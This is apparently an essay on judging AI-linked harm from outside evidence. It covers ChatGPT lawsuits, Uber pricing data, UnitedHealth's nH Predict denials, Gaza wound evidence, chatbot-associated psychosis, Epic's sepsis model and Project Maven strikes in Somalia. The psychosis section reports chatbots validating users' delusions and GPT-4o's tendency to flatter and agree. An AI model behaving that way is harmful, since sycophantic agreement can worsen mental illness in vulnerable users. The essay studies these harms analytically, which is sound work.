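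Because both sides have the transcripts, either can supply a passage that the other leaves out. The judge can check the sealed material, though readers outside the court can't. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and also written something dangerous, so OpenAI's count doesn't refute the family's allegations. Even complete transcripts can't show what Adam would have done without the chatbot. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to block conversations about self-harm. Proving that would require the company's internal records.

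The case has since become part of a larger group of ChatGPT suits. Court papers list it in a petition to coordinate them (Superior Court of California, 2026), and a judge granted coordination of 12 wrongful death cases around the start of February (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation could last years. In August the court was still approving the team of lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side.

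Uber drivers had to ask for their records. People in the UK and the EU can legally demand a copy of the personal data an organization holds on them, and Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit, made such requests for drivers. Binns and colleagues pooled the results from 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, to find out what changed when Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Uber had previously kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25 percent. Now its software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip, and drivers no longer see the fare.

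One driver learned from a passenger that she paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking passengers what they paid. His story shows that Uber kept half of one fare, but the pooled data was needed to show how much it typically kept.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
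| Hourly pay, not counting that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but don't deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change.

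Before the study appeared, Uber had responded to press reports that it took as much as 47 percent of some fares. A spokesman said that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for years. The unchanged mean supports Uber's statement, but it doesn't show the shift in which trips Uber earns most from. Suppose Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare. Its average rate is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 percent. Binns and colleagues found a similar pattern, with Uber taking a larger share of higher fares. After paying the driver, Uber kept £11.70 for each hour spent on a trip, up from £8.47.

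The records contained no trip numbers, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their timestamps. In February 2022 the "original fare" field apparently stopped showing what the passenger had paid, which left a year without usable figures for Uber's share. When the field seemed to return to normal, the researchers confirmed it by asking drivers and customers what passengers had paid. Testimony can therefore be used to check an operator's records, as well as being checked against them.

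The drivers were volunteers from a population of about 100,000, and the study used data that Uber had supplied after the change. Drivers whose pay had fallen had more reason to take part, which may have inflated the figure of 93 out of 114. Selection can't explain why Uber kept half the fare on some trips, because under the old system it kept 25 percent of every fare. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers. Kala (2025) assembled a similar US dataset of about 2 million trips by 647 Uber drivers.

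### Appeals and the nH Predict lawsuit

Patients who appeal are also a self-selected group. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, based on an allegation that appeals reverse over 90 percent of denials. The plaintiffs make the allegation about appeals "upon information and belief," which means they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. UnitedHealth responds that the figure appears to come from market-wide data that go beyond its own plans. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the 90 percent error rate was circulating online as breaking news in September 2026.

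The complaint also says that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, but the plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage, a government-funded program run by private insurers and used mostly by older people.

Even if both figures were right for nH Predict, they would not be enough to estimate its overall error rate. With 0.2 percent of denials appealed and 90 percent of appeals successful, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. The share of all denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if every other denial was correct, to 99.98 percent, if every other denial was wrong. Withheld records lead to the same kind of worst-case bounds, but here the missing information is about patients who never appealed.

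To narrow the range, an outsider needs to know how much more likely wrongly refused patients are to appeal than rightly refused ones. Multiplying that ratio by the odds that any given denial is wrong gives the odds that an appealed denial is wrong. If the appeals bodies decide correctly, a 90 percent reversal rate puts the odds for appealed denials at 9 to 1.

| Wrongly refused patients' chance of appealing, compared with rightly refused patients' | Share of all denials that are wrong |
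|---|---|
| One-third as high | 96% |
| The same | 90% |
| 9 times as high | 50% |
| 81 times as high | 10% |

The complaint's error rate of 90 percent depends on the assumption in the second row. Patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which would make the true rate lower. But the complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth relies on patients being too ill or too poor to appeal. If the patients who most need care are the least able to appeal, the true rate could be higher.

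Better data on appeals would raise the lower limit on the error rate. The health policy organization KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials in 2023, and that insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 percent of those. If every reversal counts as an error, the share of denials that were wrong ranges from about 9.6 percent, if no unappealed denial was wrong, to 97.9 percent, if all of them were. These figures cover all insurers and many kinds of care, so the range is not an estimate for nH Predict.

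A reversed denial doesn't necessarily mean the software made an error. nH Predict's estimates include how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. A doctor could wrongly end coverage without looking at the estimate, or an appeal could succeed because the patient sent in new medical records.

UnitedHealth says that doctors make every denial without relying on the nH Predict software. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, who are nurses and other clinicians, can approve care but not deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to a doctor for individual review. The memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. So even by the company's account, the software could affect when a patient's coverage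 comes into question.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims proceed. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could win them without proving a 90 percent error rate.

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth now have a legal right to some of the records that patients could not get. By February 2026 the company had produced over 5,500 documents. In March, the *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required it to hand over more, including documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and what the company's internal AI review board said about it. The order covers documents from as far back as 2017, before UnitedHealth used the software, so that the plaintiffs can look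 for changes in its practices. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the software's data, rules and source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, so the plaintiffs will probably be unable to rerun the model on a patient's case.

UnitedHealth has also agreed to produce the number of notices it issued telling patients their coverage was ending, which would help supply a denominator. It has offered a sample of patients' administrative records too. If the sample is random, independent doctors could use it to estimate how many of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong.

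The two sides were still arguing over documents in August, when the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) accused UnitedHealth of withholding parts of its Medicare pricing bids. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients. Fact discovery is due to end in March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

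## Medical evidence from individual patients

Doctors can often work out what injured a patient without help from the operator. They list the possible causes and look for findings that are more likely under one cause than the others. Mimi Syed, an American emergency doctor who worked in Gaza, told the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant about a four-year-old girl named Mira. A scan showed a bullet in her head, and her parents said an armed quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, had shot her.

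Syed saw the bullet on the scan, but she knew about the drone only from the parents. Medical records often mix these two kinds of evidence, because doctors write down both what they find and what patients tell them. The scan is good evidence of the shooting, but it can't show whether a person or software aimed the weapon, because the bullet would make the same wound either way.

### Gunshot wounds in Gaza

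*Patterns of war related trauma in Gaza during armed conflict* (El-Taji, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 78 international health workers, conducted within three months of their leaving Gaza. Respondents used logbooks and shift records to report how many injuries of each type they had treated, choosing from ranges such as 6 to 10. Counting each range at its lower end gave a total of 23,726 injuries. Separate questions about weapons gave a count of 6,960 injuries, 4,635 from explosives and 2,325 from firearms. About 38 percent of the firearm injuries were to the arms or legs, 10 percent to the head and 10 percent to the chest.

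The survey is better evidence of which weapons were used than of where shooters aimed. El-Taji and colleagues describe the many deep burns as consistent with incendiary and fuel-air weapons, though a fire started by an ordinary bomb can also cause deep burns. The survey covers only people who lived long enough to reach a clinician, so it probably understates the share of shots that hit the head or chest. It also doesn't separate children's gunshot wounds from adults'.

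For an inquiry published in September 2025, the newspaper De Volkskrant asked 17 foreign doctors how many children aged 15 or under they had seen whose only gunshot wound was to the head or chest. Fifteen had seen such cases, 114 in all. The doctors left out any case they were unsure about, but some relied on memory, and the newspaper could not entirely rule out that two doctors had counted the same child.

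Two forensic pathologists examined dozens of the doctors' photographs and X-rays and confirmed that bullets, not shrapnel, had caused the wounds. Frank van de Goot argued that the bullets lodged in children's skulls must have been fired from far away, since a faster bullet would have gone straight through. Wim Van de Voorde thought it highly likely that these were long-distance shots aimed at the head or neck with military ammunition, but said the photographs were not good enough to support legal conclusions.

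The evidence that these were bullets is strong, but the evidence that they were fired from long range is weaker, because bullets also slow down when they ricochet or pass through a wall. Even long range wouldn't prove that the shots were aimed, since a stray bullet from a distant gunfight could also lodge in a skull.

The argument for deliberate aim therefore depends mainly on how many children were hit and where. Mart de Kruif, a former commander of the Dutch army, told de Volkskrant that with more than a hundred such cases the chance of accident was virtually zero. But the newspaper asked doctors only about children hit in the head or chest, so its count doesn't show what share of all the children shot had these wounds. Stray fire could explain the 114 head and chest cases if the same doctors had also seen 1,000 children shot in the arms and legs, but it would be a poor explanation if they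 had seen only 20.

A BBC investigation, summarized by de Volkskrant, looked at more than 160 children who had been shot and found that 95 of them, nearly 60 percent, had been hit in the head or chest. In El-Taji and colleagues' survey, the head and chest together account for 20 percent of firearm injuries. The gap could mean that someone was aiming at children's heads and chests. But the survey covers all ages and leaves out people who died before reaching a clinician, and the BBC may have found the gravest cases most easily.

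Several doctors also noticed that the wounds seemed to vary by day, mostly to the head one day and mostly to the abdomen or groin another. They suspected that soldiers were choosing a body part to target each day. Nick Maynard, a British surgeon, said conditions were too chaotic to keep a daily record. Without one, it is hard to distinguish a real pattern from a few memorable days, because random events also cluster.

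The wounds alone don't show who fired. Witnesses interviewed by the BBC in 59 cases attributed 57 of the shootings to the Israeli military and two to Palestinian fire. Israel's prime minister and military leaders have consistently denied that soldiers deliberately shoot civilians. The military replied to de Volkskrant on some subjects but did not answer its questions about deliberately shooting at children. Save the Children (2026) reports that a United Nations Commission of Inquiry concluded in June 2026 that Israeli authorities and security forces had been deliberately targeting Palestinian children.

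Even proof of deliberate aim would not show that AI was involved. A soldier may have chosen the target alone or fired at someone software had flagged, and a drone's pilot may have steered it by hand or let software steer it. Most of what outsiders know about Israeli targeting software comes from insiders. Medical evidence could still help investigators decide which records to seek. If they could prove that a drone fired a particular bullet, they would know to look for that drone's flight log.

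### Chatbots in psychiatric records

Doctors have also reported patients whose psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations) appeared or worsened while they were using a chatbot. The patient's phone may hold a complete record of what the chatbot wrote, even though the chatbot leaves no physical trace in the body.

*“You’re Not Crazy”* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who became delusional while using a chatbot intensively. In her chat logs, the chatbot validated and encouraged her delusions. She had also slept too little and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions resolved after hospital treatment with antipsychotics. They returned three months later, when she had stopped the antipsychotics and restarted the stimulants, and was still using chatbots heavily. Because several things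 changed together, her doctors could not isolate the chatbot's effect.

Physical illness can also complicate the diagnosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with delusions, hallucinations, confusion, a low fever and a week of total insomnia. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The messages are strong evidence of the chatbot's output, but the fever and confusion could have pointed to a physical cause, and doctors investigated extensively for one.

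A case report shows that chatbot use and psychosis occurred together in one patient. A case series describes many such patients and can show what they have in common. Neither can show whether psychosis is more common among chatbot users than among similar people who don't use chatbots. Researchers need a controlled study, which includes a comparison group, to determine that.

The largest case series so far come from searches of health records. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT," according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the search also covered misspellings and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two raters read the notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening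 delusions. Some other patients had used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms.

Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only chatbot use that staff had written down. Many cases probably went unrecorded. But some of the 38 patients might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot, so 38 is not a firm minimum for the number harmed. The university says the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

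For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the December 2022 to April 2026 records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
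|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Another possible explanation is that staff ask new patients more questions about their recent habits. The comparison also can't test whether chatbots worsen psychosis, because the raters put patients in the first group only if they judged that this had happened. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of those 28 cases, and that it had brought on symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three.

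Staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter and agree with users. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but say their design can't establish causation. Chatbots were also becoming more popular, and doctors were hearing more about the problem. Østergaard attributes part of a similar rise in the Danish records to greater awareness among staff.

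Heavy chatbot use may also be a symptom of psychosis. Someone becoming manic may sleep less and talk more, and someone growing paranoid may avoid friends and turn to a chatbot. Suppose chatbots have no effect on psychosis, but one in ten healthy people use them heavily, compared with four in ten people who are becoming psychotic. A study of 100 new patients and 100 healthy people would then find about 40 heavy users among the patients and 10 among the healthy people. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) used a survey that measured psychosis risk and AI use at the same time, which can reveal an association but can't show which came first.

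A better study would record how much people use chatbots before any of them becomes ill, then compare those who later become ill with those who don't. Heavy users might still differ in other ways, such as loneliness. Researchers could hardly assign patients to heavy use at random, but they could randomly choose some to receive help cutting back. A chatbot company could give a more cautious model to a random half of its users, an experiment that outsiders can't run.

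Chat logs can help establish the order of events by showing whether a strange belief first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's. UCSF (2026) announced in January that its researchers and colleagues at Stanford would compare patients' logs with their treatment records. But like the transcripts in the Raine family's lawsuit, the logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

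*The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, concludes that existing evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard nevertheless believes that doctors know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. These positions are compatible, because a doctor can reasonably advise caution on weaker evidence than a court would need to hold a company responsible.

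### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. City AM's *ChatGPT* puts the share of users at roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. It also reports an estimate of 0.15 percent for suicidal thoughts or emotional overreliance on ChatGPT.

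Bergson and colleagues say their figure of 0.013 percent "converges with" OpenAI's. All these percentages measure different things, including the Danish figure, which looks even closer to OpenAI's.

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus University | Patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose chatbot use worsened their psychosis | 215,712 patients receiving mental health care | 0.013% |
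| OpenAI | Users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania | All users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania | All messages | 0.01% |

The hospital studies count apparent harm among people already in psychiatric care, over periods much longer than a week. OpenAI counts signs of illness among all its users in a given week, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them. The numbers are therefore similar by coincidence and don't corroborate each other.

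Outsiders can check the multiplication behind the figure of 560,000 but not how OpenAI decided which conversations to count. OpenAI says these conversations are extremely rare, which makes them hard to measure. If its detection method found every real case but also wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 other users, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people would be false alarms. If the method instead raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true number would be 1.12 million.

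The weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The total would be 560,000 if the same people show signs every week, and about 29 million if they are different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range with its account records.

An independent psychiatrist could check the estimate by reading a random sample of conversations, if OpenAI allowed it and protected users' privacy. The sample would have to be large, because at a rate of 0.07 percent, 10,000 randomly chosen users would include only about seven with signs of psychosis or mania. Reading only the conversations that OpenAI had flagged would be quicker and would reveal false alarms, but it would not reveal missed cases.

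Outsiders can test how ChatGPT replies to messages written to sound psychotic. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, every version that researchers tested this way gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate they considered unacceptable. OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by then, so the results may not apply to what people were using. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives error rates from the company's own mental health tests, but those tests were built around cases that its models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the rates don't represent average traffic, so multiplying them by 560,000 would not give the number of people who received a bad reply.

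### How hospitals tested a secret sepsis model

Hospitals have been able to test one secret AI model much more thoroughly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells health record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it is easier to treat when doctors recognize it early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although it was proprietary.

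Researchers usually report the accuracy of such a model as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 30 and 60, and three without it score 10, 20 and 40. Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect model would score 1.

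*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's sepsis scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. It found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay. Doctors would have had to evaluate about eight patients with alerts to find one case.

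Much of the disagreement was about what counted as a success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. An alert is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that didn't matter clinically.

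The researchers could evaluate the model without Epic's code. The hospital ran it on its own patients, so it had both their scores and records of who later developed sepsis. Those records included patients for whom the model had raised no alert, so the researchers could count missed cases as well as false alarms. Few other outsiders have both a system's outputs and the outcomes. But hospitals are outsiders only in relation to Epic. A patient who wants to know whether staff ignored an alert needs records that the hospital controls.

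Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested adjusted versions at four US health systems, using 227,091 hospital visits. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. Epic's figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were consistent with these results. But when the alert threshold was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

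Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed how much a model's measured accuracy depends on the method of evaluation. They tested the unadjusted second version on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Massachusetts hospitals. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and researchers often judge it by each patient's highest score. By that measure, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

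The first method makes the model look more accurate because it uses information doctors don't have at the time. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. The hourly method is closer to how doctors experience the alerts, but its results depend on the time window researchers choose. Wong, Currey and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, perhaps partly because their hospitals had adjusted the model.

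An alert can also affect the data that researchers use to judge it. A doctor who sees one may order a blood culture and antibiotics, which are both part of the usual research definition of sepsis, so the model can appear to have been right. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged this problem, although sepsis rates at their hospitals had not changed noticeably after the new version arrived. Tuttle and colleagues avoided it because their hospitals were running the model without showing its scores to staff. In both studies, the definition of sepsis left out patients whom doctors never treated for it, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed would not count as an error.

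These validations are strong evidence of the model's output and error rates at the hospitals that ran them. They don't show whether the alerts save lives, and Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure that.

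## Comparing populations before and after an AI system arrives

The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model had a score for every patient, but most outsiders don't know which cases involved AI. They may still know when a system arrived and how much harm people suffered before and after. They can then ask, as epidemiologists do about a suspected cause of disease, whether harm changes with exposure, other things being equal. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill wrote in *The environment and disease* (1965) that the decisive question is whether changing some feature of the environment would change how often the unwanted event happens.

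### Study designs

The simplest design is a before-and-after comparison. Suppose an insurer refuses 10 percent of claims in the year before it introduces scoring software and 16 percent in the year after. The software explains the whole rise only if nothing else that affects refusals changed. If the insurer also told its staff to cut costs in the second year, that instruction is a confounder, something that affects the outcome and changes along with the exposure (here, the software).

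An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before and after a system arrives, so that an analyst can see whether a trend already existed. Suppose the insurer refused 7, 8, 9 and 10 percent of claims in the four years before the software arrived, and 11 and 12 percent in the two years after. The average rises from 8.5 to 11.5 percent, but the refusal rate was already rising by one point a year and continued at the same pace. A sudden jump in the year the software arrived would be better evidence of an effect, though another change that year could also explain it.

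Analysts can also compare places the system reached with places it didn't. If an insurer's refusal rate rises from 10 to 16 percent in offices with the software and from 10 to 14 percent in offices without it, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points, because the rate rose 4 points even without the software. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. It assumes that the refusal rate would have risen equally in both groups without the software. That assumption fails if, for instance, the insurer installed the software first in the offices it most wanted to make stricter.

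### Project Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia before and after the arrival of Project Maven, the Pentagon program whose software detected the vehicle at Barisha. According to Shabibi, Katrina Manson reported that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an air base where US special forces were stationed. By then US forces had been attacking armed groups in Somalia, mainly al-Shabaab, for more than a decade. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), compares the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the main figures.

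| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The deaths per strike and the calculations that follow are based on Airwars' totals but are not Airwars' own.

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes and about 19 from the higher death rate per strike. This split depends on the order of the calculation. If there had still been 64 strikes and only the death rate had risen, there would have been about 8 additional deaths. The other 11 of the 19 occurred because strikes became both more frequent and deadlier.

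The rise from 64 to 153 strikes is much too large to be due to chance, but the change in how often a strike harmed civilians could be. One in seven of the first 64 strikes is about 9, or 14 percent, and more than a fifth of the later 153 is at least 31, or 20 percent. Using these counts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +17 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a slight fall as well as a large rise. With about three times as many strikes, the same difference in percentages would have been statistically significant. Deaths per strike are no more conclusive, because a single strike on a full minibus can noticeably change the average.

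Shabibi gives only the month of Maven's arrival, so a strike near that date could be counted in the wrong period. According to witnesses cited by Defense One (2019), a drone strike on the village of Illimey in early December 2017 killed five civilians. If Airwars counted those deaths in the later period but Maven arrived after the strike, the correct averages are 0.46 deaths per strike before and 0.49 after, and most of the difference disappears. If Airwars counted them in the earlier period but Maven arrived before the strike, the correct averages are 0.32 and 0.55.

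### How reliable the counts are

Airwars assembles its counts from news reports, social media, military statements and other sources, and the allegations vary in quality. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* described Airwars' Somalia database when it first appeared in 2020. At that time, US Africa Command, which runs US operations in the country, had acknowledged two civilian deaths since 2007. Airwars counted 71 to 139, using only incidents that the military had confirmed or for which Airwars had at least two credible sources.

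Common Dreams gives a later Airwars total of 92 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007. The Maven analysis counts at least 104 deaths in two periods that together cover only four years, so it probably includes weaker allegations. Airwars' broader counts are higher. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports a minimum of 134 alleged deaths in Donald Trump's first term alone. Weaker allegations wouldn't distort the comparison if they were equally common in both periods, but they may not have been.

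Recorded harm can also rise because investigators look harder. In March 2019 Amnesty International published a report on civilian harm in Somalia after investigating on the ground. The report included a December 2018 strike that, according to Africa Command, had killed only militants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* now lists one possible civilian death in that strike, citing Amnesty. If investigators paid more attention to later strikes than to earlier ones, some of the apparent increase in harm comes from better detection.

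Airwars may also have attributed some strikes to the wrong country. A news article archived by News Sniffer describes a United Nations analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017. The UN classed only 14 as US-supported and blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the 57 civilian casualties. *Appendix A* (2023), a compilation of Airwars data that UCLA's Promise Institute published with an article on the campaign, lists 329 likely US air strikes, of which Africa Command had claimed 245. The compiler notes that the other 84 could be undeclared military strikes, CIA strikes or strikes that were not American. CIA strikes might not belong in the comparison either, since the CIA may not have used the software at Baledogle.

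### What else changed

Shabibi names several other changes that could have increased civilian deaths. The most important came in March 2017, when Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the change also let forces target anyone they deemed a member of al-Shabaab, rather than only suspected members they judged a threat to the United States, and with less coordination between agencies. Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that the new rules led Africa Command to carry out strikes it would not have carried out before.

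The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Looser rules and quicker approval could each raise the number of strikes and the share that harm civilians, as careless use of AI would.

Palantir, the company behind the current Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war. The quoted reply is a general claim about the product and doesn't address the Somalia figures. Palantir stepped in after Google left the program in 2018, so the reply may not apply to the software that first reached Somalia. The change of contractor is also a problem for the analysis, because the same system may not have been in use throughout the two years.

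Yemen is a rough test of whether looser rules could have increased strikes without AI. The US also designated parts of Yemen an area of active hostilities in March 2017. Informed Comment (2018) reports 125 US strikes there in 2017, more than in the previous four years combined. Maven can't explain that rise, because according to Manson's reporting it wasn't introduced even in Iraq and Syria until December at the earliest. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, over three times as many as in the year before.

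A proper difference-in-differences study would need data on both countries through 2019 and proof that Maven did not reach Yemen. The two wars would also have to be similar enough that, without Maven, strikes in both would have changed in the same proportion. The 2017 figures therefore show that a change of policy can greatly increase strikes, but not how much of the later increase in Somalia was due to policy.

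### When the rise began

The dates in *Appendix A* allow a rough interrupted time series. The appendix lists air strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda and leaves out claims that Airwars judged unsubstantiated, so its totals are a little lower than those in the Maven analysis. Airwars' incident codes mark which strikes had reported civilian harm.

| Period | Air strikes | With reported civilian harm |
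|---|---|---|
| June to November 2017 | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| December 2017 to May 2018 | 23 | 6 (26%) |
| June to November 2018 | 32 | 8 (25%) |
| December 2018 to May 2019 | 63 | 10 (16%) |
| June to November 2019 | 25 | 4 (16%) |

June to November 2017 is a better baseline than the full two years before Maven, because the looser rules already applied but Maven had not yet arrived. At that pace, US forces would have carried out 124 strikes over the next two years. The list contains 143, only 15 percent more. Strikes more than double in the Maven analysis because about two-thirds of its earlier period falls before the rule change.

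The share of strikes with reported harm rose from 16 percent in those six months to 20 percent over the following two years. The baseline included only five harmful strikes, so this difference could also easily be due to chance.

The number of strikes fell in the first six months after Maven arrived, peaked a year later and then dropped again. This doesn't rule out an effect, since staff may have needed time to learn the software and engineers may have needed time to improve it. The baseline is short, and 10 of its 31 strikes came in November 2017. If that month was unusually busy, the pace might have fallen even without Maven, and the comparison would then understate any increase Maven caused.

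Later strike counts also suggest that policy matters a great deal. DeCamp (2026), in *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*, reports 63 US strikes in 2019 and 124 in 2025. In between, Common Dreams counts 51 strikes over the four years of Joe Biden's presidency. The Pentagon kept Maven during those years, but US troops were out of Somalia for part of them, and it isn't public how much the remaining forces used the software there.

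### Whether Maven caused the extra strikes

Maven could be responsible for more than the 19 deaths that came from deadlier strikes, because it may also have caused some of the extra strikes that account for the other 35. Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes is consistent with the program's goals, which included finding more targets and speeding up attacks on them. If software finds a vehicle that no analyst had noticed and the military then bombs it, the strike itself is an effect of the software.

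In that case, the number of strikes would be a mediator, a step through which the cause produces the outcome. A researcher who wants to know whether smoking shortens lives should not limit the comparison to smokers and nonsmokers with equally healthy lungs, because smoking kills partly by damaging the lungs. Similarly, a study that measures only deaths per strike would miss any deaths that Maven caused by making strikes more frequent.

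If Maven led to 30 of the 89 additional strikes and had no effect on how deadly each one was, it would have caused about 15 civilian deaths, at 0.52 deaths per strike. To replace the assumed 30 with a real figure, an investigator would need to know how the military first found each target and whether people would have found it without Maven.

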